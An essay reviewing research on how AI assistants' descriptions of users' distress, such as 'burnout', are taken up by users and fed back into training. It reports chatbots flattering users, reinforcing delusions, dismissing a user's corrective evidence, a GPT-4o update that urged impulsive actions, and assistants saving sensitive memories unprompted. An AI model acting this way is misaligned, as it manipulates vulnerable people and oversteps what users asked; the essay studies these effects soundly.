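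Only 4% of those messages explicitly asked ChatGPT to save something, using words such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT saved information from the other 96% without being asked, as OpenAI's documentation allows when the information might be useful later. The search could have missed requests in unusual wording, but not nearly enough to change the overall result.

About half of the memories (52%) had psychological content, a broad category that includes preferences and goals. Of these, 73% recorded a desire and only 14% recorded an emotion, so about 7% of all memories recorded an emotion. One recorded that a user "has been feeling lonely at times". Even fewer memories contained health information, but about a third of participants had at least one that did, even though OpenAI's documentation indicated that ChatGPT wouldn't save sensitive details unprompted.

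The researchers also report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said, but this figure is actually the average share of a memory's words that appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. On average, only 47% of the words appeared in the message that prompted the memory. GPT-4o's ratings, which largely agreed with those of human checkers on a sample, are a better guide. It rated 77% of the memories as stated by users directly or in other words, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

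Neither measure can detect a label that came from the assistant. Suppose ChatGPT suggests that Nora has burnout, she writes back that she has burnout, and ChatGPT saves "User has burnout". The memory would count as directly stated, because the researchers compared memories with the users' messages, not with ChatGPT's earlier replies. The donated files include ChatGPT's side of the conversations, so someone could check who used each label first.

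Earlier memories may also influence later ones. The researchers suggest this because word overlap jumped when they included past memories. An old note could help produce a new one that appears to confirm it. This is criterion endogeneity within a single account, and it can happen without retraining the model.

### How a saved line affects later replies

One memory in the study recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". A memory like this takes effect when it is added to a later prompt. If ChatGPT saved it about Nora in March and she asked in May whether to apply for a promotion, the May prompt would include both her question and the line about her fear of failure.

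1. The product adds the saved line to the text that the model receives along with her question.
2. The model processes the line with everything else, so it affects the activations from which the model produces its reply.
3. Without the line, the reply might compare the pay and hours of the two jobs. With it, the reply might encourage her not to let fear hold her back.
4. If Nora answers that fear probably is the problem, the assistant has new text that supports the old note.

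The reply in step 3 doesn't have to mention the note. The example is invented, but there is evidence that memories change replies enough for people to notice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared replies written with and without access to their memories. They preferred the version with memories in 43.3% of comparisons when the model had instructions to personalise cautiously, but in only 34.6% when it had instructions to personalise aggressively. In the aggressive case, they preferred the version without memories 49.3% of the time. These were general conversations, so the result doesn't show how people react when the memory concerns their mental health.

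A note about a user may not affect a model in the same way as an inference from conversation. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit statements, such as "I don't have much money", scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on inferences from natural conversation, not far above chance. A note is also an explicit statement, so a model may represent "User is stressed" differently from stress it has inferred from Nora's messages. Experiments on notes are therefore weak evidence about the effects of inferences, and vice versa.

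Notes can easily become outdated, since fear before a deadline may pass in a week. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models fabricate user profiles, describes existing memory systems as biased towards keeping what they have saved. In its own test, models were instructed to delete an entry only if a new message directly contradicted it. Under that rule, Nora's recovery alone would not remove a note about her burnout, because people who feel better seldom say they are no longer burned out.

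An assistant that remembers past conversations can help someone in distress by sparing them from explaining everything again each time. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which what a chatbot had learned about its users helped it give effective health advice, particularly to women in places with poor public health systems and long waits. It also warns that people confide more as they trust an assistant more. General-purpose products can therefore build up sensitive histories even though nobody designed or tested them for long-term mental health support.

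### How people react to inferences about them

Users can read their saved memories, but they rarely see what a model could infer by combining them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows users these inferences. It extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history, then uses a language model to draw conclusions that the person never stated. In one example, a user asks for help with a note requesting sick leave and mentions that she can still finish some work that night. The tool infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

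Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Most were curious rather than upset, and the average comfort rating was 4 out of 5. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. A woman who read that she might be socially isolated said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference but hadn't expected that anyone could draw it from what she had written.

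Other inferences were wrong, often because the tool misclassified the purpose of a message. When one participant pasted in a job description, the tool treated details from it as facts about the participant. It treated another participant's single request as a lasting habit. That participant complained that a system can treat something mentioned once as "a large core memory", and wanted to be able to tell the system it was wrong. Inferences about distress seem especially prone to this kind of error, because people ask about depression when writing essays or novels, or on behalf of friends.

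The inferences came from the research tool, so they don't show what ChatGPT infers or uses. The participants were few and unusually familiar with AI, and they may have been more curious than most people because they had agreed to examine their own histories. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but people sometimes revise their view of themselves after reading a profile, so that figure may overstate how well the tool described them before they read its inferences.

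## How people take up the descriptions they are given

Nora can accept the word "burnout", argue with it or forget it by the evening. Even if she uses it with her friend, she may do so only because it is quicker than describing her week. Experiments on how people take up labels mostly record what people say about themselves, so they seldom show whether a label changed a person's state, their view of it or only their choice of words.

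### Altered feedback about oneself

Skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats slightly, which happens during both stress and excitement, so a reading can be interpreted either way. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) used this ambiguity in an experiment with 64 people. The system presented skin-conductance data to one group as a sign of being "alert and engaged", to another as a sign of being "stressed", and to a third without an interpretation.

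The system's interpretation significantly influenced which emotions participants thought they had. Participants described ways of testing the system's output but deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

The outcome was people's judgement of themselves, so it shows how they described their states, not whether those states changed. Someone who reads that she is stressed may become tense, or she may interpret the alertness she already felt as stress. Either would produce this result.

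Nora has less reason to defer to her assistant, which has no measurements of her, only what she typed. In a survey of 188 people that accompanied the experiment, many expected emotion trackers to give objective measurements, and few people would expect that of a chat. But the assistant gives her a list of signs to check. When she recognises three of them, she may feel she has confirmed the label herself, although many tired people with other problems would recognise the same three.

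In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly change a person's earlier answer and see whether the person notices. Harald Merckelbach, Marko Jelicic and Maarten Pieters (2011) had 78 students rate how often they experienced common psychological symptoms. In an interview about the answers, the researchers presented two of the ratings as higher than the student had given. About 63% of the students did not notice. Those students tended to give the two symptoms higher ratings when they filled in the questionnaire again, even a week later.

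This experiment also measured reports of symptoms. The symptoms may have become more frequent, but a simpler explanation is that students remembered the altered answer or wanted to be consistent with it. The method differs from ordinary suggestion because the students thought the false rating was their own. Nora knows, at least on the first day, that "burnout" came from the assistant. Her position would be closer to the students' if the assistant saved the word as a memory and later presented it as something she had said.

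### A bias that passes from people to an AI and back

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) built most of a feedback loop in the laboratory, using judgements about other people's faces. One of their experiments had three stages.

1. People looked at sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set was, on average, more happy or more sad. They leaned slightly towards sad, choosing it about 53% of the time.
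2. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers. It chose "more sad" about 65% of the time. When a set is hard to judge, a network that is rewarded for matching people does best by always giving their commoner answer, so a slight lean becomes a strong one.
3. New participants judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%.

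People who saw other people's answers did not develop the bias in the same way, partly because those answers were less consistently biased than the network's. In other experiments, an accurate AI made people more accurate, so what people learned from the AI evidently depended on its quality.

Findings about how people judge strangers' faces may not apply to how they judge their own feelings. Nora has private evidence about her tiredness, which should make her harder to influence than someone looking at a photograph. But there is no correct answer to whether a bad month counts as burnout, whereas a set of faces has a correct average, so participants could in principle notice that the network was wrong.

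*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a chatbot study that comes closer to self-description. The emotional tone of the chatbot's replies influenced how people rated their own mood. Their mood itself may well have changed, since a cheerful conversation can cheer someone up. But a mood rating records only how good or bad a person feels, and two people who give the same low rating may describe the feeling differently, one as grief and the other as burnout.

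### When workers saw an AI's ratings of them

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) gave people detailed descriptions of themselves and recorded what they did with them. ASPECT uses a language model to read someone's messages and meeting transcripts from the past 90 days and fill in a 92-item questionnaire about how that person communicates. Twenty workers at one large organisation answered the questionnaire themselves, then saw the AI's ratings beside their own, with quotations from their messages and the AI's reasons.

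The workers went through the results trait by trait, which produced 411 evaluations.

| What the worker decided | Evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's rating from the start | 141 | 34% |
| Kept their own rating and rejected the AI's | 142 | 35% |
| Settled on a middle value | 42 | 10% |
| Adopted the AI's rating | 31 | 8% |
| Made no clear decision | 55 | 13% |

In another passage, Shang and colleagues report that 99 evaluations, or 24%, ended in a search for a middle value. The counts in the table are safer to use because they add up to 411, though the researchers estimate that each category could contain five to ten doubtful cases. By the table's counts, workers who disagreed with the AI and reached a decision kept their own rating about two-thirds of the time.

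The questionnaire covers communication at work, but a few of the traits it measures, such as tension and worry, are close to distress. One worker read an extract from a tense exchange, remembered feeling "really uneasy at the time" and accepted that they had underestimated their tension. Another rejected a high rating for worry, because looking for risks is part of a project manager's job. A third said that colleagues' comments did affect them but that they never showed it in writing, so the AI could not have detected it.

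Some changes concerned only the meaning of a word. One worker, who understood ingratiation as sycophancy, gave themselves 1 out of 5 for it, while the AI gave them a 4. After seeing that the AI's examples were ordinary compliments, they settled on a value between 2 and 3. Others accepted that they were humorous or charming but rejected the words "teasing" and "flirting".

ASPECT separates self-reports from behaviour unusually well. The messages already existed when the workers changed their ratings, so only the workers' view of their past behaviour could have changed. It is less clear why it changed, because the workers also saw quotations from their own messages and may have been responding to that evidence rather than to the AI's opinion. Nora's assistant offers a general list of signs, with no quotations from her own messages.

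The AI also flattered workers, rating them as more precise than they rated themselves by an average of 1.69 points on the five-point scale. Some concluded that they had been too hard on themselves, and one said that "its assessment of my personality is better than my own assessment". People might be more resistant to a suggestion that they are unwell. Each worker took part in a single two-hour session with a researcher present, so nobody knows whether the new ratings lasted.

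A close but imperfect description can also be worse than a vague one. In the second half of the session, workers compared replies that the AI had written on their behalf. One worker likened the personalised replies to a badly moulded mask, which is less comfortable than a cheap one that isn't shaped to the face. Even so, workers ranked the version based on ASPECT's profile first in 42.5% of cases, ahead of a generic version (32.5%) and one based on their own ratings (25%).

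### Suggesting a label and confirming one

The workers were reacting to descriptions that came from the AI. Often, though, the user supplies the description and the assistant only agrees. Someone who writes "I have ADHD and can't finish anything" has already chosen the label. Other cases fall in between. If a user says that parties make him anxious and the assistant replies with advice about social anxiety disorder, the assistant has reused the word "anxious" but turned an ordinary complaint into a diagnosis.

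Each case calls for a different comparison. To tell whether the assistant's suggestion influenced Nora, a researcher would need to know whether she would have called herself burnt out without it. For the user who already said he had ADHD, the researcher would need to know what he would have believed if the assistant had questioned the label or simply helped him plan his work. He might have described himself in the same words either way, but believed them less firmly in one case.

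Confirming and suggesting labels also affect the loop differently. An assistant helps preserve whatever words people bring when it confirms their labels, but when it suggests labels, it can introduce the same word to thousands of people who had been using different ones.

Sycophancy, which raters' preferences can encourage in post-training, helps explain why models confirm what users already believe. Training models to be warmer can make this worse. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained several language models to give warmer, more empathetic replies. The warmer models made more factual errors, promoted more conspiracy theories and more often agreed with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

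That last result is worrying for anyone who talks to an assistant while feeling low, but the researchers tested beliefs that were plainly wrong. A user who says he has ADHD may be right, and an assistant that contradicted every self-diagnosis would also do harm.

One experiment suggests that people's opinions can be hard to change once formed. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some discussed the topic with a chatbot that took a position, and others only read a statement. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position shifted considerably more, towards the participant's. Both shifted more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant, and either was most likely to shift after the participant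 had told a personal story.

Conversations about distress consist largely of personal stories, and assistants with a memory feature have personal information, which both suggest larger shifts than the average in this experiment. Jiang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people easily changed weakly held attitudes but resisted persuasion on those tied to their identity. If self-descriptions work the same way, Nora is easiest to influence in the first conversation, when she has no word for her trouble. After months of telling people she has burnout, she might be as hard to persuade otherwise as the participants were about GPS trackers.

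### How a belief could grow during a conversation

An assistant can make a suggestion in a single reply, but people talk to assistants for months. Dohnány and colleagues propose that a belief can strengthen on both sides of a long conversation, a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. Their title refers to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

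1. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues are excluding her.
2. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable, in fluent and confident language.
3. The user takes the reply as an independent opinion and becomes more certain. People tend to give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, which makes this step easier.
4. Her next message is firmer. The chatbot reads it along with everything before it, and its next reply goes further.

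For this to happen, the user would have to overlook how much of the chatbot's opinion came from her. Dohnány and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate sycophancy. They also expected people to be more easily swayed if they thought of a chatbot as humanlike, but found little direct support. In a general knowledge task, the chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in people's beliefs better than its perceived consciousness did.

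To test the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the user and the chatbot. Every conversation began with the user saying that her team had not invited her to lunch. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. After ten turns, another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The analysis then tested whether each side's rating predicted the other's next one:

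$$u_t = 0.374\,c_{t-1} + \dots \qquad c_t = 0.450\,u_{t-1} + \dots$$

Here $u$ is the user's paranoia, $c$ is the chatbot's, and the dots stand for other factors, including the same speaker's earlier paranoia. Both coefficients come from Dohnány and colleagues' 2025 preprint and are positive and statistically significant.

The coefficient for the chatbot is informative about GPT-4o-mini, which adapted to a paranoid user in ways that could be unhelpful. The coefficient for the user is not evidence about people, because the worried woman was played by a language model with the same training as the chatbot, including any tendency to go along with what it reads. A real person might change the subject, ask a colleague about the lunch or close the app. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking, and they call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

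### Chat logs from delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between chatbots and 19 people who felt harmed by them. These people or their families supplied 391,562 messages. Many came through a support group, and journalists had already reported on some of the cases. A language model labelled every message using 28 categories, including users stating delusional beliefs and chatbots claiming to be conscious.

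The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. Moore and colleagues report that the chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and told the user how exceptional it was. Such a reply confirms the user's idea while also suggesting new ones.

Some users' beliefs seem to have started with the users themselves. One asked the chatbot to list the powers he had in his body, and it did. Another came to believe that he could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. A third tried to correct the chatbot with articles and other people's accounts, but it dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger.

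The software also found 2,477 messages in the logs in which users said they had a mental disorder, whether diagnosed by a doctor or by themselves. Fifteen of the 19 people sent at least five such messages. The true number of messages is probably lower, because human readers confirmed only six of ten flagged messages in a small check. The category also doesn't record who used the label first, so the count can't show whether any of these people learned a diagnosis from a chatbot.

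Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same data to estimate who influenced whom. Their model predicts the probability $p$ that a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH}$$

The term $z_{CH}$ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and $z_{HH}$ is the accumulated influence of the user's own. Each new delusional message raises the relevant $z$, which then decays at a constant rate per turn. The coefficients $\beta$ weight these influences, and $\alpha$ is the user's baseline. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

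| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Turns until half has faded | Average effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger one. On average, it multiplied the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 1.5. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was larger still, tripling the odds of a delusional message, so a chatbot that had endorsed an idea tended to keep endorsing it.

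If the same holds for ordinary labels, an assistant that has called Nora's trouble burnout will keep using the word in that conversation, whether or not she repeats it. Sycophancy would not explain that, because the assistant would be agreeing with its own earlier description rather than with Nora.

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it predicted the messages much less well. This is evidence that influence ran both ways, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot's messages caused the user's. For example, a user who has spent the evening reading about faster-than-light travel may steer the conversation towards it. If the chatbot is the first to state a delusion about it outright, its message will predict the user's next one without having caused it. The labelling could also have created some of the link, because the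 software read the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled. A delusional reply from the chatbot might therefore have made the user's answer look delusional too. In a validation sample, human raters agreed with the software on only about two thirds of the user messages it labelled delusional.

Mehta and colleagues stress that the labels describe what a message contains, not the user's conviction, distress or illness. A user playing along with a story could write the same text as a believer, although the labelling instructions were meant to exclude fiction and jokes.

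The sample is extreme as well as small. Everyone in it had felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so anyone who received the same flattery and dismissed it would be missing. Most of the messages with a known model came from conversations with GPT-4o, and OpenAI has changed its training since then. The sample had too few GPT-5 conversations for a proper comparison, though they also contained sycophancy and delusions.

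By the time they volunteered, the participants had also taken up a newer description of what had happened to them, often with help from the support group. Moore and colleagues consider this useful because having words for such an experience can help people come forward and get treatment. Taking up a description can therefore do good, and people can replace one account of themselves with another.

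### Reports from psychologists, case notes and users

Some people who adopt a label from an AI assistant also see a psychologist. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in the United States. According to EMARKETER's *Three-quarters of psychologists say patients discuss AI during therapy sessions*, 77% had patients who talked about using AI for mental health support, 39% had spoken with patients who used it to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional.

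These are percentages of psychologists, not patients. If every psychologist saw 40 patients a year, and patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves always said so, about 39% of psychologists would see at least one such patient even if only 1.2% of patients had done this. The real share of patients could be much higher, because many don't tell their therapists that they use chatbots.

The association invited more than 22,000 psychologists, and fewer than 6% took part. Those with experiences of AI to report may have been more likely to respond. According to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026), 97% of respondents believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours. This figure measures concern about what could happen, and although that concern may be well founded, psychologists have a professional interest in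 the answer.

The survey's published percentages do not show whether the AI first suggested the diagnosis or how often the patient was right, and both matter for uptake. A patient who "used AI to self-diagnose" may have seen a video about ADHD and then asked whether her symptoms fit, in which case the AI confirmed or rejected a label she already had in mind. Some of these patients may have come to therapy only because an assistant had given them a word for their trouble.

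Psychiatric case notes cover more serious outcomes. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of a large psychiatric service and, according to Moore and colleagues' summary, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The notes mention a chatbot only if the patient or the clinician raised the subject and the clinician thought it worth recording, so many cases could be missing. The study looked for harm, so the 38 wouldn't include a patient who had benefited from a chatbot's explanation. Notes are also a poor record of how patients describe themselves because they are in the clinician's words. A clinician may write "depressed" when a patient says she is burnt out.

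Interviews preserve more of what users themselves say. Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people with mental health conditions, nine of whom described using a chatbot to make sense of their thoughts. One asked it to break his stress into steps: why he need not worry, how to understand the feeling and what to do about it. Another felt that he was wasting his life, and the chatbot kept reminding him that he cared for his mother part-time. He said this helped with his confidence and anxiety. The description he took up came from facts he had supplied and contained no diagnosis.

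A third participant told the chatbot about his worries at work, and it asked whether he could talk to his manager. Nora's assistant might have given a similar reply if it had responded to her dread of work without naming it.

Some participants also told chatbots things they kept from professionals. One had deliberately withheld information from his therapist but felt that ChatGPT would not judge him. In such cases the chatbot may have had a fuller account than the therapist, so its interpretation could have been better informed, but the therapist had no chance to correct it.

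These interviews probably under-represent people who reject what a chatbot tells them. Participants had to have used a language model for support within the past week, so most had probably found chatbots useful enough to keep using them. Someone who dismissed a chatbot's claim that she was burnt out and never used one again would not have qualified.

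## How users' words return to training data

Nora now starts her chats by writing that she has burnout. Before that sentence can affect a later model, a developer has to collect it, keep it through filtering and train on it. Her chats are the most direct route, but the word "burnout" can also reach training data through her ratings of replies, her public posts and even her medical record.

### What four companies do with chats

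*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers and found that all six train on what users type and on the replies they receive. The conversation in which Nora learned the word contains both the assistant's suggestion and her acceptance of it, so a developer that trains on the whole conversation trains on both together.

OpenAI trains on chats from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", and OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats unless the user saves them. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out keeps new conversations out of training. Nora's first chats about burnout may already have been used for training by the time she finds the setting.

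In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked existing users whether it could train on their chats, and required an answer from anyone who wanted to keep using Claude after 8 October. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allowed training unless a user disabled it. People who click through such notices without reading them may therefore allow training without realizing it.

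With a user's permission, Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years, so how someone describes themselves during a few bad months could help train several successive models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that withdrawing permission keeps a user's old and new chats out of future training, but does not remove them from training runs already in progress or models already trained. Under *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may also use chats flagged for safety review to train its safety team's models, whatever the user has chosen.

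Google trains its models on Gemini chats while the user's Keep Activity setting is on. According to the May 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read some of these chats and suggest better replies, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who thought "burnout" was a hasty guess could therefore correct it before Google trained a model on the exchange, but a reviewer who liked the guess could reinforce it.

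Meta's rules vary most by place and product. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's interactions with its AI features, and adds new data continuously. PolitiFact found in November 2025 that people who posted publicly or used the chatbot could not opt out, though Fortune (2025) reported that European users could. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users of the personal agent it launched in September can also opt out. Meta does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, according to *Privacy Matters* (Clark, 2023, updated 2025). If a friend pasted Nora's message into Meta AI to ask how to support her, Nora's description of herself could enter training without her knowledge.

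| Company | When it trains on consumer chats | How a user can stop it | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By default on Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off the setting, or use temporary chats | Training data for as long as "reasonably necessary"; temporary chats for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | If the user's setting allows it | Turn off the setting, delete the chat, or use incognito chats | Up to 5 years with permission; deleted chats go within 30 days |
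| Google | While Keep Activity is on | Turn off the setting, or use temporary chats | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read the chat; 72 hours with the setting off |
| Meta | By default | Opt out in Europe or in Muse | No fixed period published for training data |

A company may use far less data than these policies permit. The policies also don't specify what a developer does with a chat. If the developer trains a model to reproduce the whole exchange, the model learns to suggest burnout to people like Nora. If the developer keeps only her question and has someone write a better answer, the model may learn to ask about her sleep.

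Privacy filters probably don't block this route. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. But a filter that removed Nora's name, employer and city would leave "I have burnout", which identifies nobody. A filter that removed every statement about health would block the route, and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* points out that developers may remove sensitive material without disclosing it in their policies.

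### Special rules for health

OpenAI has loosened its rule on training with health conversations. When it introduced a separate health space in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would not use conversations there to train its foundation models. Health is now available throughout ChatGPT for eligible American users. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* of November 2026, the company doesn't train on medical records or fitness data that a user syncs, but it may train on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's ordinary training setting. Chats from the earlier version stay in a separate project with the old controls, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*.

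The same notice lets users choose whether OpenAI trains on their "conversations and memories". ChatGPT writes most of its memories unprompted, so the training data could include its own summary of Nora, such as "User has burnout", alongside anything she wrote herself.

Meta (2025) promises not to use conversations about health to choose ads, but that promise doesn't cover training. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for American states with special health privacy laws, allows the company to use health data "in an aggregated form" to improve its services. A count of how many people mention burnout would be aggregated data, and it would contain no sentences for a model to imitate.

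### Ratings reward the replies people like

A thumbs-up adds a judgement of the assistant's words to whatever Nora has written. Developers commonly turn such judgements into training by building a reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$. For two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same message $x$, a standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

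Software adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for whether Nora actually has burnout. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly.

A developer can also add thumbs from ordinary users as an extra reward, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a reply naming burnout scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.9 on thumbs, while a reply asking about sleep and a doctor's visit scores 0.8 and 0.5. The second reply has the higher total when $\lambda$, the weight on thumbs, is below 0.5. Above 0.5, training pushes the assistant towards naming burnout, even though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed.

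OpenAI had trouble with a signal of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, released on 25 April 2025. The blogger lennxa, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes the company as saying that the model had begun "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, reproduces this explanation. In a longer account in May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but in a passage that Willison (2025) highlights,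 the company says that together they weakened its primary reward signal.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown. The episode is still the best evidence that using feedback to update an existing model can change how an assistant responds to people's emotions, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT suggested more diagnoses.

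OpenAI's pre-release tests shared a weakness with the training. The company tries new versions on a small number of users and compares them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which replies people prefer. A model that has learned to please raters will tend to do well on such a test.

Rating a reply can also make a conversation available for training after a user has opted out. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google may use feedback along with the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic separates a rated conversation from the user's identity, stores it for up to five years and may train on it. If Nora turned off training and later rated a reply in her conversation about burnout, her whole account could still become training data.

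### Posts that people and assistants write

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public forums, blogs and posts among the company's sources and states that OpenAI may train on what readers contribute to them. The owner of a forum can block OpenAI's crawler, but an individual member can't. This route is slower than ratings, since someone has to collect the post before a new round of training can use it. A post can also affect models for much longer than a rating, because it may stay online for years and any developer can copy it.

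An assistant's wording can reach a forum in three ways. A user may write a post using a phrase she picked up from the assistant, she may ask the assistant to draft the post, or an automated account may post an AI-written reply. Only the first two involve a user's self-description. Software that detects AI writing would catch the drafted post and the automated reply, but probably not the post the user wrote herself.

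Estimates of AI text online vary widely by type of site. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), sampled 65,000 English-language articles and estimated that AI wrote about half of new ones by late 2024. Its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release and missed 0.6% of the AI articles that the firm generated as a test. Such articles include a lot of marketing, and few describe a difficult period in the writer's own life.

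Forums are a better guide. Zhen Sun and colleagues, in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2025), estimated that the share of AI-written posts on Reddit rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in October 2024. On Quora, a question-and-answer site, it rose from about 2% to 39%. ChatGPT did not exist in January 2022, so most of the 1.31% is probably detector error, and the real increase on Reddit was probably about one percentage point. Neither study gives a figure for mental health forums. The share there could be lower if people are less willing to let software write about their despair, or higher if they want more help with that than with other subjects.

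People also pick up assistants' vocabulary and use it aloud. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), analysed transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. The method works because "delve" had been fairly rare and had no other obvious reason to spread. A similar rise in "burnout" would be weak evidence of assistants' influence, because the word was already common and had plenty of other reasons to spread.

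Developers can also bypass users by training on synthetic data, which is text that models generate. OpenAI increasingly does this, and Meta does too. If a developer asks a model to invent a thousand tired users and it makes most of them say they are burnt out, a successor trained on that text learns to associate tiredness with the term "burnt out", even though no real person adopted it. The successor would look the same if real users had picked up the term from the model and repeated it.

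### Notes in the medical record

When Nora tells her doctor that she has burnout, the doctor may write the word in her notes. Some clinics use AI software that listens to the appointment and drafts the note. The software could keep her phrase, replace it with a clinical term, or turn "I think I'm burnt out" into a plain statement that she is. The doctor is supposed to correct any errors, but at the end of a long day can easily approve a summary that looks reasonable.

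Medical notes are private, so crawlers can't collect them from the open web, and OpenAI by default doesn't train on data from its products for healthcare organisations. This makes medical notes the most heavily blocked route into a general assistant's training data. Nora could still get the note's wording into that data by syncing her record with ChatGPT and asking what the note means. OpenAI wouldn't train on the record, but its health notice allows training on the conversation and on "content derived from" the record if her settings permit. A sentence that began in a chat could then return to the training data looking as if a doctor had endorsed it.

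Specialised models that hospitals and companies train on medical records could learn directly from notes that other AI systems drafted.

### What people decide not to write

AI companies influence what users choose to tell an assistant. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want someone to review or use, and Google gives similar advice about confidential information. People who follow this advice may leave out the worst parts of their story, switch off training or use a temporary chat. Those with the most to hide will probably do this most often, so the chats left for training may describe milder problems than users actually have.

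The assistant's own behaviour can have the same effect. Suppose 100 users are close to despair, 100 are worn out, and all of them say so at first. If warnings and helpline banners then lead half of the despairing users to stop describing how they feel, despair falls from a half to a third of the descriptions. A developer might see this fall as a success, even though nobody feels any better.

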